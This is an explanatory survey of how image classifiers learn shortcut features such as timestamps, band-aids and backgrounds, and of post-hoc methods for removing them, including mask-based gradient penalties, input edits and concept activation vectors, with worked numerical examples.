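# Removing learned shortcuts from trained neural networks: pixel masks, latent-feature shifts and concept penalties compared

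## Shortcuts and what it means to correct a trained network

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes. Training adjusts the network's weights, the many numbers that determine its output, until its answers match the labels on a large set of example images. Any regularity that helps match the labels can become part of the network's decision rule, even if it has nothing to do with the task. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a pneumonia detector that did well on chest X-rays from several hospitals but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. The network had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and based its predictions largely on that hospital's pneumonia rate.

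A *shortcut feature* predicts the label in the training data but is not a valid basis for the decision. By Geirhos and colleagues' practical test, such a feature helps on test data from the same source as the training data and fails on data that differ systematically. Validity is a human judgment, and Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019) concede in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* that it often depends on what an expert expects of the model. Researchers call reliance on a shortcut feature a Clever Hans strategy, after a Berlin horse of the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its examiner's body language.

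### The tench and the timestamp

A tench is a freshwater fish and one of the thousand classes in ImageNet, a standard collection of about 1.3 million labeled photographs. In *From Hope to Safety*, Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023) pasted a camera-style timestamp onto half of the tench images in the training data. To make the networks more sensitive to the timestamp, they also pasted it onto 0.1% of the images from all classes and changed the label of those images to "tench". VGG-16, an older but widely used image network, then classified 68.7% of ordinary test images correctly, but only 43.5% when every test image had the timestamp.

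Because of the relabeling, that drop probably exaggerates the effect a camera setting would have by itself. In a class of average size, the relabeled images would outnumber the real tench with a timestamp by about two to one. They are also closer to what Anders and colleagues call a backdoor, a pattern that somebody plants together with a false label, than to a naturally occurring flaw in the data. ImageNet does have a natural shortcut for tench, though. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) note in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* that most images labeled "tench" show a fisherman holding the fish.

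The timestamp is an *artifact*, a shortcut feature that a person can name and label in individual samples. Each image gets one *artifact label* (some papers say confounder label), a yes or no for whether it contains the artifact. Networks can also learn shortcuts that nobody has named yet. Geirhos and colleagues mention high-frequency patterns that are almost invisible to the human eye. A method that starts from artifact labels cannot correct such shortcuts until somebody finds them.

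### Groups, and why validation data miss the fault

All samples that share both a class and an artifact label form a *group*, so two classes and one artifact give four groups. Suppose that 1,000 images show tench or other fish, and that nearly all the tench images carry a timestamp while nearly all the others do not. A network that classifies by the timestamp alone then produces the following result.

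| Group | Images | Network's answer | Accuracy in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tench, timestamp | 490 | tench | 100% |
| Tench, no timestamp | 10 | other fish | 0% |
| Other fish, timestamp | 10 | tench | 0% |
| Other fish, no timestamp | 490 | other fish | 100% |

The network classifies 980 of 1,000 images correctly, or 98%. Its *average group accuracy* (AGA), the mean of the four group accuracies, is 50%, and its *worst group accuracy* (WGA), the lowest of the four, is 0%. A second network that relies on the fish and classifies 90% of each group correctly has an AGA and WGA of 90%, but ranking the two networks by overall accuracy favors the one that relies on timestamps.

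Practitioners usually rank models by overall accuracy on validation data split at random from the same collection as the training data. A random split reproduces the correlation between shortcut and label in every part. Geirhos and colleagues demonstrate the problem with a toy dataset of stars and moons, in which stars always sit at the top right or bottom left of the image and moons at the top left or bottom right. A network can classify the training data and the ordinary test data equally well by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller) or by location. A small fully connected network learned location. It scored well on the ordinary test data, but its accuracy fell to random guessing when the experimenters moved the shapes around.

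The proportions in the table come from *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026). Delzer and Bender trained networks on 1,000 images split into groups of 49%, 1%, 1% and 49%. In one of their datasets, the network has to tell whether a small red square is dark or bright, and background brightness is the shortcut. The trained network scored 97.5% on the validation images, with an AGA of 49.7% and a WGA of 0%, almost exactly the values calculated above. On a separate test set with equal groups, its overall accuracy was 51.1%.

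Measuring accuracy separately for each training group would not have exposed the problem either, because the network scored 100% in all four. It had memorized the eight images in each of the two minority groups, where the shortcut fails. The validation set held only two images from each minority group, so correcting the prediction for one of them raises that group's accuracy by 50 points and the AGA by 12.5. Delzer and Bender therefore consider AGA on such a set an unreliable guide for choosing between corrected models, though still a better measure than overall accuracy. Using group accuracies requires artifact labels and enough minority samples to make the accuracies reliable.

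WGA is the stricter of the two measures. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) describes it as a measure of how a method performs when the test data are heavily skewed toward the hardest group. AGA weights all groups equally, so it can rise even when accuracy on the worst group falls.

### Clean and biased accuracy

Group accuracies are hard to use when there are many classes. ImageNet's 1,000 classes, each with and without a timestamp, make 2,000 groups, and in many experiments the artifact occurs in only one class, which leaves some groups empty. Dreyer and colleagues therefore report *clean test accuracy*, on images without the artifact, and *biased test accuracy*, on images with it. The 68.7% and 43.5% for VGG-16 are its clean and biased test accuracies.

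The meaning of these two numbers depends on how the experimenters built the biased set. If the 1,000 fish images are simply split by timestamp, the timestamp-only network scores 98% on both halves, so the test doesn't reveal the fault. Dreyer and colleagues avoided this for tench by pasting the timestamp onto test images of every class, which breaks the link between timestamp and tench. For CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, they instead selected existing test images with a visible shirt collar and didn't control the mix of hair colors in that set.

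The gap is reversed in *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026), where the uncorrected network scores higher on images with the artifact than on clean ones, presumably because the artifact appears with its usual class and so helps the network classify them. Correction succeeds in that setting if the two accuracies converge, whereas in the tench setting biased accuracy must rise toward clean accuracy without clean accuracy changing.

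### Extractor, head, gradient and attribution map

A network computes its answer in layers, each taking the output of the one before. One can cut it at any layer. The part up to the cut is the *feature extractor*, which turns an image *x* into a list of numbers **a**(*x*), the *latent activations*. The part after the cut is the *head*, which turns those numbers into a prediction:

*f*(*x*) = head(**a**(*x*)).

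Dreyer and colleagues cut the network after the last convolutional layer because they expect different concepts to be most cleanly separated there, but they leave open whether this is always the best place to cut.

The *gradient* of an output lists, for each number that feeds into it, how fast the output changes when that number alone changes slightly. If the tench score has a gradient of 3 with respect to some activation, raising that activation by 0.01 raises the score by roughly 0.03. Training uses the gradient with respect to the weights, while the gradient with respect to the pixels or latent activations measures how sensitive the prediction is to each of them.

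An *attribution map* is a heatmap that scores how much each pixel contributed to an output. Delzer and Bender use a common technique, layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the output score and hands it back through the network layer by layer, in proportion to what each neuron contributed. If two neurons contributed 3 and 1 to a score of 4, they receive three quarters and one quarter of it, and each passes its share further down. Nothing gets lost on the way, so the pixel scores add up to the output:

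*f*(*x*) = Σ *R*(*x*ᵢ).

For a network that reads timestamps, much of this sum should lie on the timestamp. In one of Delzer and Bender's examples, the maps for a smile classifier trained on watermarked portraits highlight the watermark and sometimes leave out the mouth. A few sensible-looking maps don't show that a network is free of shortcuts, though, since not every image contains the artifact. Anders and colleagues add a more basic warning, citing other researchers who altered networks so that the maps became arbitrary while the predictions stayed the same.

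### What "after training" covers

*Post-hoc correction* tries to remove a trained network's reliance on the artifact without training a new network. It makes sense only if the trained network already contains something better to rely on. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds, a benchmark of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Its two large groups hold 3,498 and 1,057 training images, and its two small ones hold 184 and 56. A network trained on data with this imbalance reached a WGA of 73.8% on ordinary test images and 93.7% when the test backgrounds were replaced with plain gray. For a network trained with no minority images, the same change raised the WGA from 38.4% to 94%. So the networks had learned to recognize the birds but gave too much weight to the backgrounds.

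These networks had started from weights trained on ImageNet, which may have helped. But Kirichenko and colleagues found a similar result without pretraining, using images that stack an easy picture on top of a harder one. They could read the harder feature from the latent activations in most settings. The exception was when the shortcut matched the label in every training image and was also much easier to learn than the harder feature, as with handwritten digits above cars and trucks. In such cases, a correction that leaves the extractor unchanged can draw on much less information about the harder feature.

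Corrections differ in how much of the network they change. The lightest kind leaves every weight unchanged and inserts a fixed operation between the feature extractor and the head to alter the activations. It requires no further training, but the user must be able to modify the network at that point.

A heavier option is to fine-tune the head, which means training it further with the extractor frozen. Kirichenko and colleagues retrain only the last layer, on a small dataset with groups of equal size, and report that this takes minutes on a single graphics processor even for large ImageNet models. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert applied the procedure to medical images in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023). They found that it can raise the accuracy of the worst group, but that the network remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

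One can also fine-tune the whole network, which allows the extractor to change. Delzer and Bender do this with Group DRO, which gives more weight to groups with high error. Researchers normally use Group DRO to train networks from scratch, but Delzer and Bender apply it to networks that are already biased.

The alternative is to clean the data and train again. Anders and colleagues grant that this is easy to implement, but object that deleting the affected samples also deletes the useful features they contain, which hurts most when data are scarce. In the fish table, deleting every image with a timestamp leaves 490 images of other fish and 10 of tench, and cutting all groups down to the size of the smallest leaves 40 images in total. Dreyer and colleagues add that careful cleaning by hand can take an impractical amount of labor, and that cleaning, resampling and image-level augmentation often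 fall short without full retraining. Collecting more images in the same way doesn't solve the problem either, because large datasets keep their systematic biases, as Geirhos and colleagues point out.

The other reason to correct a network instead of retraining it is to save computation, though the saving varies more than the phrase "a few fine-tuning steps" suggests. Dreyer and colleagues fine-tuned for ten passes through the training data, compared with 150 passes for the original training on skin-lesion images. On ImageNet they had started from publicly available weights and needed only 5 to 13 passes to teach the networks the timestamp shortcut, so correcting it took about as many passes as teaching it. Correction still avoided training an ImageNet model from scratch. Somebody with plenty of unaffected data and a small network may reasonably prefer to retrain.

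### What a person has to supply

The main post-hoc methods fall into three families, which require different input from the person who found the artifact. In one family, the person outlines the region containing the artifact, such as a timestamp, in each affected image, and fine-tuning then penalizes the network for being sensitive to pixels inside the outline. Drawing outlines is slow, and *A survey on Concept-Based Approaches for Model Improvement* (Gupta and Narayanan, 2024) lists the need for extra human attention data as a major limitation of methods that align a model's attention with that of people. Dreyer and colleagues did not have to draw their timestamp masks because they had pasted in the timestamps themselves. The approach also requires an artifact that can be outlined, which rules out a color cast over the whole image.

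The other two families need only a yes-or-no artifact label for each image, and clustering attribution maps can produce some of these labels semi-automatically. Both families use a concept activation vector, a direction that represents the artifact and is computed from the latent activations of images with and without it. Methods that shift activations move every image's activations along this direction until they all resemble those of images with the timestamp, or all resemble those of images without it. Methods that penalize sensitivity leave the activations unchanged and fine-tune the head until a small step along the direction no longer changes the output.

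## Penalizing attention to marked image regions

In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) proposed a training loss, usually abbreviated RRR, that penalizes a network for being sensitive to pixels that a person has marked as irrelevant. The marks form a binary mask *A*, in which *A*ₙᵢ is 1 if pixel *i* of image *n* should not affect the answer and 0 otherwise. Write *y*ₙₖ for the true label (1 for the correct class *k*, 0 for the others), *p*ₙₖ for the probability that the network gives to class *k*, and θⱼ for the network's weights. The loss is then

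*L* = −Σₙ Σₖ *y*ₙₖ log *p*ₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σᵢ (*A*ₙᵢ · ∂/∂*x*ₙᵢ Σₖ log *p*ₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σⱼ θⱼ².

The first term is the cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, which falls to zero as the probability of the correct class approaches 1. The second term is the sum of the squared gradients of the summed log-probabilities with respect to each pixel inside the mask. The third keeps all the weights small, which makes the network's response smoother. Ross and colleagues chose λ₁ so that the first two terms were similar in size, which meant 1,000 in most of their experiments.

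An unmarked image has a mask of zeros and adds only cross-entropy to the loss, so a person doesn't have to mark every image. Ross and colleagues also considered the opposite approach of requiring large gradients on the valid pixels, but nobody knows in advance how large those gradients should be.

The log-probabilities matter because a confident network's probabilities barely change with the input. With two classes, let *z* be the tench score minus the score for other fish, so that the probability of tench is *p* = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ). The gradient of *p* is the gradient of *z* times *p*(1 − *p*), and at *p* = 0.9999 that factor is only 0.0001. The gradient of the sum of the two log-probabilities has the factor 1 − 2*p* instead, whose magnitude at *p* = 0.9999 is almost 1. But this factor is zero at *p* = 0.5, so an image exactly on the decision boundary adds nothing to the penalty, no matter how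 strongly the timestamp affects its score.

### One fine-tuning step

Ross and colleagues trained with this loss from the start, while Dreyer and colleagues used it to fine-tune networks that had already learned a shortcut. A network with two inputs can illustrate one step. Its output is *z* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, where *x*₁ is a fish pixel and *x*₂ is a timestamp pixel. The trained network has *w*₁ = 1 and *w*₂ = 2, so it gives the timestamp twice the weight of the fish. In an image of a tench with a timestamp, both pixels equal 1.

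The forward pass gives *z* = 3, a tench probability of 0.953 and a cross-entropy of 0.049. A backward pass to the pixels gives gradients of −0.91 for the fish and −1.81 for the timestamp. The mask keeps only the timestamp's gradient, so the penalty is 1.81², or 3.28. A second backward pass differentiates the whole loss with respect to the weights. With λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 0, the derivative is 0.61 for *w*₁ and 3.88 for *w*₂. A step of size 0.1 lowers *w*₁ from 1 to 0.94 and *w*₂ from 2 to 1.61.

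The fish weight falls too, even though the fish isn't marked. Less confident predictions bring the factor 1 − 2*p* closer to zero, so the network can reduce its penalty partly by lowering its confidence on all images with a timestamp. Images without a timestamp counteract this, because they have no penalty and their cross-entropy pushes *w*₁ back up.

### Replacing the gradient with a contribution score

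The second backward pass uses a lot of computing resources because it differentiates a derivative. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019) note in *Interpretations are Useful* that even the simplest gradient-based penalties more than double the memory needed for training. Their alternative, contextual decomposition explanation penalization (CDEP), keeps the form of the loss but scores the region differently.

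Contextual decomposition splits the output of every layer into a part β that comes from the marked pixels and a part γ for everything else. Each layer passes both parts on separately, and their final values add up to the network's score. In the two-pixel network, the score of 3 splits into β = 2 for the timestamp and γ = 1 for the fish. CDEP adds the absolute difference between β and a target value to the cross-entropy, with a target of zero for an artifact. Unlike the gradient in RRR, which measures how the score would respond to a slight change in the pixels, β measures how much the pixels contribute as they are.

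All of this happens in the forward pass, so one can freeze the early layers and fine-tune only the last ones. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) objects that every type of layer needs its own rule for the split, and that the method may not fit some architectures, such as attention-based networks.

Rieger and colleagues tested CDEP on photographs of skin lesions from the ISIC archive, where about half of the benign images and none of the malignant ones contain a colorful band-aid. They started from a VGG-16 with ImageNet weights and trained only its final layers. On test images without band-aids, the F1 score (a combination of the share of cancers found and the share of cancer predictions that are correct) was 0.61 with CDEP and 0.56 without. The simpler remedy of leaving out the training images with band-aids gave 0.59, more than half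 of CDEP's gain.

Both penalties rely on the assumptions that the artifact lies inside the outlined region, that a low score there means the network doesn't use the artifact, and that a network that can no longer use it will use valid features instead. Any of these assumptions can be wrong even if the others hold.

### Artifacts with and without an outline

A timestamp in the corner of a photograph fits the first premise almost perfectly. Ross and colleagues built a similar case, Decoy MNIST, by placing a small gray square in a random corner of images of handwritten digits. The shade of the square indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. The uncorrected network scored 55% on the test images, compared with 96% for a network trained and tested without squares. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (2022) reports the same design with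 pictures of clothing. There, RRR raised test accuracy from 58.3% to 89.4%, about the same as the 89.1% for a network trained and tested without squares.

A band-aid that touches the lesion is harder to mask accurately. Rieger and colleagues generated their masks automatically, by cutting each image into segments of similar color and selecting those that differed strongly from typical skin. A dark lesion also differs from skin, so a segment where the two touch could easily include both. If the mask is too wide, the penalty discourages the network from using part of the lesion's border, which doctors use in diagnosis, and if it is too tight, the network can still use the uncovered strip of band-aid as a shortcut. Ross and colleagues penalized marked pixels softly instead of deleting them, partly because they expected marks to be imprecise. This limits the damage from an imprecise mask, but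 any lesion pixels inside it still receive the same penalty as the band-aid.

A brightness shift affects every pixel, so the only accurate mask is the whole image. RRR then becomes a general penalty on all pixel gradients, which Drucker and Le Cun had proposed in 1992 and which can improve accuracy on new data by itself. But this penalty does not specifically target sensitivity to brightness. Raising every pixel value by the same small amount changes a score by that amount times the *sum* of the gradients, while RRR penalizes the sum of their *squares*. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values. If the gradient is 0.001 at each of them, the squares add up to only 0.15, yet raising every value by 0.1 raises the score by about 15. An edge detector with a gradient of 0.5 at one pixel and −0.5 at its neighbor incurs a larger penalty, 0.5, even though it does not respond to a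 brightness shift.

So a penalty strong enough to remove the reliance on brightness would first suppress the network's response to edges and shapes. Dreyer and colleagues' experiments are consistent with this. They fine-tuned networks with RRR on hand X-rays with raised brightness, and on skin images with a message hidden in the least significant bits of the pixel values. RRR tended to fail on both of these unlocalized artifacts, and the networks' attention moved to arbitrary features. It did make the localized artifacts, the timestamp and the shirt collar, less prominent in the attribution maps.

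### What a small gradient proves

A network can still rely on a timestamp when the gradient is zero, even if the timestamp is neatly outlined. Suppose that the timestamp pixels are 0 or 1 in every training image, and that the tench score jumps from low to high as they pass 0.5. The score is flat at both 0 and 1, so the gradient and the penalty are zero on every training image, although the timestamp alone determines the network's answer.

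*Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (Heo, Piratla and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates this failure in a small network with two inputs, one valid and one irrelevant. After training with the gradient penalty, the decision boundary ran parallel to the irrelevant axis at each training point, as the penalty required, but it curved between the points, so the irrelevant input still affected many answers. Strong weight decay straightened the boundary. The paper also proves a similar result for Gaussian processes, a class of smooth random functions. Even if the derivative with respect to the irrelevant input is exactly zero at every training point, changing that input still changes the output, and the change becomes negligible only for very smooth functions. The penalty therefore needs heavy smoothing to work away from the training points, but this smoothing also makes the valid features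 harder to learn.

The same paper measured the effect on images of a handwritten digit next to a color patch that reveals the label. After training with the gradient penalty, the typical gradient on the patch was only 0.0023, but this was still about a quarter of the gradient on the digit because the penalty had shrunk both. An alternative that Heo and colleagues prefer left a far larger gradient on the patch, 6.7, but this was only a twentieth of the gradient on the digit. Judging the corrections by the absolute gradient on the patch would therefore favor the wrong network.

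Other researchers have deliberately separated explanations from behavior. Anders and colleagues warn that this can be done by altering the network. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021), citing Dombrowski and colleagues, notes that it can also be done by altering the input. Two images that a person can't tell apart may then receive opposite importance scores. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reviews similar attacks on LIME and SHAP, two popular explanation methods that don't rely on gradients. Under these attacks, both methods consistently produce fair-looking explanations for a model that discriminates. People who fine-tune with RRR aren't trying to deceive an auditor, but the loss can still go down because the explanation changed, even if the model's behavior didn't.

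In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) offer the most direct test of how often this happens in ordinary training. They placed small pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and planted one of three shortcuts: a colored patch in the corner, a background that matched the class, or a color cast. Their masks marked the clothing. Two of their losses used the attribution map, one by penalizing attribution outside the clothing and the other by aligning the map with the mask. These losses increased the share of attribution on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy on test images with randomly assigned shortcuts by at most 1.6 points on average. Training the network additionally on images that showed only the clothing raised that accuracy by up to 4.8 points.

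Dembinsky and colleagues chose the strength of each loss by its accuracy on that same randomized test, so the accuracy gains are probably somewhat overstated. Even with this advantage, the attribution penalties did poorly. In one patch setting, combining all their losses improved accuracy and moved the maps toward the clothing, but the maps then agreed less well with the effects of altering the highlighted pixels. They interpret this as the explanation having changed more than the model's behavior. The results come mainly from a ResNet-18 trained from scratch, and the benchmark is synthetic, so they are limited evidence of how large the gap would be for a fine-tuned medical model.

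### Perturbing the region

Heo and colleagues conclude that one should change the marked pixels and require the answer to stay correct. With **m** for the mask, ℓ for the cross-entropy and *f* for the network, their loss for an image *x* with label *y* is

ℓ(*f*(*x*), *y*) + α · max ℓ(*f*(*x* + ε ⊙ **m**), *y*),

where the maximum runs over all changes ε of at most κ per pixel and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel, so that only marked pixels change. Finding the exact maximum is too hard for a large network. One can average over random noise, search for a harmful change by following the gradient uphill for several steps (projected gradient descent, or PGD), or compute a guaranteed upper bound by passing intervals of pixel values through the network. PGD is costly because it repeats the search for every batch. Heo and colleagues recommend the interval method only for networks of fewer than four layers.

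The table gives the worst group's accuracy in three of their datasets, averaged over three runs. The first is the digit-and-patch dataset described above, with misleading patches in the test images. In the second, the network has to recognize diseased plant leaves and ignore the background, which is uniform in the test images. Each class is a group in these two datasets. The third contains skin lesions, grouped by class and whether the image shows a band-aid.

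| Training | Digits with patch | Plant leaves | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 10.5% | 54.8% | 55.9% |
| Gradient penalty (RRR) | 46.2% | 68.2% | 60.2% |
| Perturbation by PGD | 51.4% | 78.5% | 64.4% |
| Both | 95.8% | 76.7% | 67.5% |

Perturbation beats the gradient penalty in every column, and random noise, which the table omits, did worse than PGD in all three. But on the digits, neither perturbation nor the gradient penalty works well unless the two are combined. Heo and colleagues attribute this to the size of the masked region, since half of the image is irrelevant and every pixel in that half reveals the label. In a linear example where *D* irrelevant inputs each equal the label and one valid input equals the label plus noise of variance 1/*K*, training with random perturbations gives the valid input a weight of *K*/(*K* + *D*). With *K* = 10, that weight is 0.5 for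 ten irrelevant inputs and about 0.01 for a thousand. Without the gradient penalty, perturbation therefore suits a small timestamp better than a large background.

Two of Heo's coauthors later returned to penalizing the gradient. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla, 2025) penalizes the largest gradient within a certain distance of the image when only marked pixels change. This answers the objection about flat spots, because if the gradient stays below δ along the whole path between two versions of the region, the output can change by at most δ times the length of the path. The jump at 0.5 in the timestamp example would now incur a large penalty, provided it lies within the chosen distance. Ghitu and colleagues report 20% fewer test errors than the best earlier methods, and say that masks on a fifth of the training images are enough. In practice they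 too have to approximate the maximum, and a search that misses the steepest point will underestimate the model's reliance on the marked pixels.

Ross and colleagues had already considered the perturbation approach but avoided it because someone must decide which changes are sensible in each domain. Heo and colleagues use a generic rule that lets each pixel change by at most κ. This rule may work poorly for band-aids, because a band-aid with a little noise added still looks like a band-aid.

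### Where the reliance goes

The third premise holds up best on a toy dataset from Ross and colleagues, in which either of two rules was enough to classify images of 5 by 5 pixels. In one class, the four corners had the same color and the three top-middle pixels had different colors. In the other class, neither was true. Without a penalty, the network always learned the corner rule. When Ross and colleagues marked the corners, it switched to the top-middle rule, although it used a mixture of both for a wide range of penalty strengths. The switch required about 1,000 marked images, or 5% of the data, but only 50 if every training batch included some of them. When both rules were blocked, accuracy fell to chance.

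The network switched to whatever else predicted the label, and nothing in the loss ensured that this second rule was better than the first. Ross and colleagues turned this into a procedure for cases where nobody knows the right rule. They mark the pixels with the largest gradients, train again, and repeat until accuracy drops. An expert then chooses among the resulting networks.

In real images, a model penalized for using one shortcut may switch to another. Heo and colleagues point out that the benign lesions with band-aids also tend to appear at a smaller scale, a difference that outlining the band-aid does not mark. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) planted four shortcuts in images of cats and dogs and corrected different subsets of them. Worst group accuracy stayed at its minimum for 13 of the 16 subsets, because each shortcut on its own was easier to learn than the animal.

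Heo and colleagues' skin-lesion results suggest that RRR did not improve the reading of the lesions themselves. The uncorrected network correctly classified 55.9% of benign lesions without band-aids and 79.6% of cancers, presumably because it treated a missing band-aid as a sign of cancer. With RRR the figures were 67.1% and 63.2%, so the network gave fewer false alarms but missed more cancers. The mean of the two figures fell from 67.8% to 65.2%, so the network was no better overall at telling benign lesions from cancers when no band-aid was visible. Combining RRR with PGD gave 69.6% and 70.4%, a mean of 70%. This was a small improvement over the uncorrected network, but it also missed more cancers. A clinic would have to weigh those missed cancers against the higher worst-group accuracy.

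### Editing the data instead

A mask penalty adds a term to the loss and leaves the images and labels unchanged. An input edit instead changes the images so that the artifact no longer predicts the label, and training uses the ordinary loss. Some edits erase the artifact. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, for example, covers colored patches with skin from elsewhere in the same photograph. Other edits add the artifact to images of other classes and keep their true labels, which produces counterexamples to the shortcut. The perturbation methods fall between mask penalties and input edits, since they change pixels inside a mask but choose the change by noise, search or bound.

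In *Stable but Wrong*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested counterexamples on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They trained a ResNet-18 with a faint 4-by-4-pixel marker in the lower right corner of every automobile image. They then added the marker to 9,000 test images from the other classes and measured how often the prediction changed. This rate, the *shortcut sensitivity*, was 0.335, compared with 0.012 for the same network before it was trained on marked images. Accuracy on unmarked automobiles fell to 48.3%.

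Training then continued with 50 counterexamples, about half showing other objects with the marker and half showing automobiles without it. Each of five passes also included 5,000 ordinary training samples. Shortcut sensitivity fell to about 0.101, and accuracy on automobiles rose to 80.5%. A control group received the same images and labels, but without the marker on the other objects. Sensitivity fell by only 0.087 in the control group, compared with 0.234 with the counterexamples. The counterexamples reduced sensitivity more than the control images in all five independently trained networks. In networks that had never learned the shortcut, no update lowered overall accuracy by more than one percentage point.

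| Extra images | Fall in sensitivity, counterexamples | Fall in sensitivity, same images without marker |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.137 | 0.088 |
| 50 | 0.234 | 0.087 |
| 200 | 0.277 | 0.078 |

With ten extra images, most of the improvement came from continued training alone. With 50, the remaining sensitivity was still about eight times that of the clean network, so the correction weakened the shortcut without removing it. Zhang and colleagues stress that they knew the marker, could reproduce it exactly, and chose its strength so that the network would clearly depend on it. They did not run a mask penalty on the same networks, so the experiment can't rank the two approaches. It does measure behavior directly, by adding the artifact and checking how the network's answers change, so a change in explanations alone can't be mistaken for a change in behavior.

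The two approaches also fail on different artifacts. Editing requires no outlines when a program can insert the artifact, so it can handle a brightness shift, which has no useful outline but takes one line of code to add. A band-aid is easy to outline but harder to paste convincingly onto a new lesion, and a crude copy may teach the network to ignore only crude copies.

### Regions in text

In a text, the marked region is a set of words. Rieger and colleagues used simple rules to find words that refer to gender and gave them a target importance of zero. These rules mark the words more exactly than any outline marks a band-aid in an image. Because a word can't be changed slightly the way a pixel's brightness can, a gradient penalty has to act on the list of numbers the network uses to represent the word.

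A shortcut is harder to remove when it is spread over many words. If a model relies on gender to predict a person's occupation from a biography, the cue is in the name and every pronoun. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, leave the model unchanged and have a second language model rewrite each biography once for every value of the shortcut. They then average the predictions over the rewritten versions. Under their assumptions, which include flawless rewriting, an average with fixed weights ranks texts in the same order as the best possible predictor that ignores the shortcut, though its probabilities may be off. The method requires neither the model's weights nor labeled data, but every prediction takes several queries and requires a rewriting model that changes only the shortcut.

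## Representing an artifact as a direction in the network's activations

The other two families of correction work inside the network, so they don't need outlines. In a layer with 512 neurons, each image becomes a list of 512 numbers, or a point in a 512-dimensional space. Pasting a timestamp onto an image moves its point. If this moves every image's point in roughly the same direction, one list of 512 numbers can represent the timestamp. This list is called a *concept activation vector* (CAV). Kim and colleagues introduced CAVs in 2018 to measure how strongly a concept influences a network's predictions.

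### Two ways to compute it

Both estimates use the latent activations of a set of images, each with a label *t* that is 1 if the image contains the artifact and 0 otherwise. Kim and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict this label from the activations. The classifier multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold. The activations for which the sum equals the threshold form a flat boundary between the two groups, and the weights give the direction perpendicular to it, called the *classifier-CAV*.

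Most researchers use a support vector machine (SVM), which places the boundary so that the gap between the two sets is as wide as possible. Another option is ridge regression. It chooses the weights **h** and a constant *b* that minimize

Σₙ (*t*ₙ − **h** · **a**ₙ − *b*)² + λ ‖**h**‖²,

where **a**ₙ stands for the activations of image *n*, and the term with λ keeps the weights small.

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Neural Space*, turn the problem around and predict the activations from the label. They choose the **h** and **b** that minimize

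Σₙ ‖**a**ₙ − *t*ₙ**h** − **b**‖².

Here **b** describes a typical image without the artifact, and **h** is what the artifact adds to it. The solution is the *pattern-CAV*,

**h** = cov(**a**, *t*) / var(*t*),

the covariance of each activation with the label, divided by the variance of the label. For yes-or-no labels, this formula becomes very simple. If a share π of the images has the artifact, the covariance is π(1 − π) times the difference between the mean activations with and without the artifact. The variance of the label is also π(1 − π), so the factor cancels. The pattern-CAV is therefore the mean activation of the images with the artifact minus the mean activation of those without it.

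Computing it takes one forward pass per labeled image and has no settings to tune, whereas the classifier-CAV changes with λ. Both require the network's internal activations, so neither works on a model that returns only predictions.

### An illustration with two numbers

The direction that best separates two sets of points can differ from the direction that leads from one set to the other, as Haufe and colleagues pointed out in 2014 in work on brain imaging. The following invented example shows how.

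Suppose a layer has only two neurons, with activations (*t* + *n*, *n*), where *t* is 1 if the image has a timestamp and 0 otherwise. *n* stands for something else in the image that raises both activations equally, such as the amount of fine detail, and is independent of the timestamp.

| Image | First neuron | Second neuron | First minus second |
|---|---|---|---|
| No timestamp, *n* = 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
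| No timestamp, *n* = 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Timestamp, *n* = 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Timestamp, *n* = 5 | 6 | 5 | 1 |

No threshold on the first neuron's activation separates the images with a timestamp from those without one. Subtracting the second activation from the first removes *n* and leaves exactly *t*, so training the classifier gives weights proportional to (1, −1). But adding a timestamp to any of these images raises the first activation and leaves the second unchanged, so the artifact's true direction is (1, 0). The cosine between the two directions is 1/√2, or about 0.71, so they are 45 degrees apart.

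The pattern-CAV does not have this error. The mean activations are (4, 3) with the timestamp and (3, 3) without it, a difference of (1, 0).

The classifier-CAV, (1, −1), gives the second neuron as much weight as the first, even though the second doesn't respond to timestamps. Shifting activations along this CAV would therefore alter the second neuron unnecessarily, and penalizing sensitivity along it could miss the shortcut. If the head adds the two activations, its output stays the same along (1, −1), so the penalty is zero, yet every timestamp still raises the output by 1.

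The size of the error depends on how much unrelated variation, or noise, the neurons share. Let the shared noise have variance *s*², and let each neuron also have its own noise with variance σ². A proof by Pahde and colleagues implies that the classifier then tends toward the weights (1, −*s*²/(*s*² + σ²)). If the two variances are equal, the weights are (1, −0.5) and their cosine with the correct direction is 0.89. Without shared noise, the classifier-CAV points in the correct direction.

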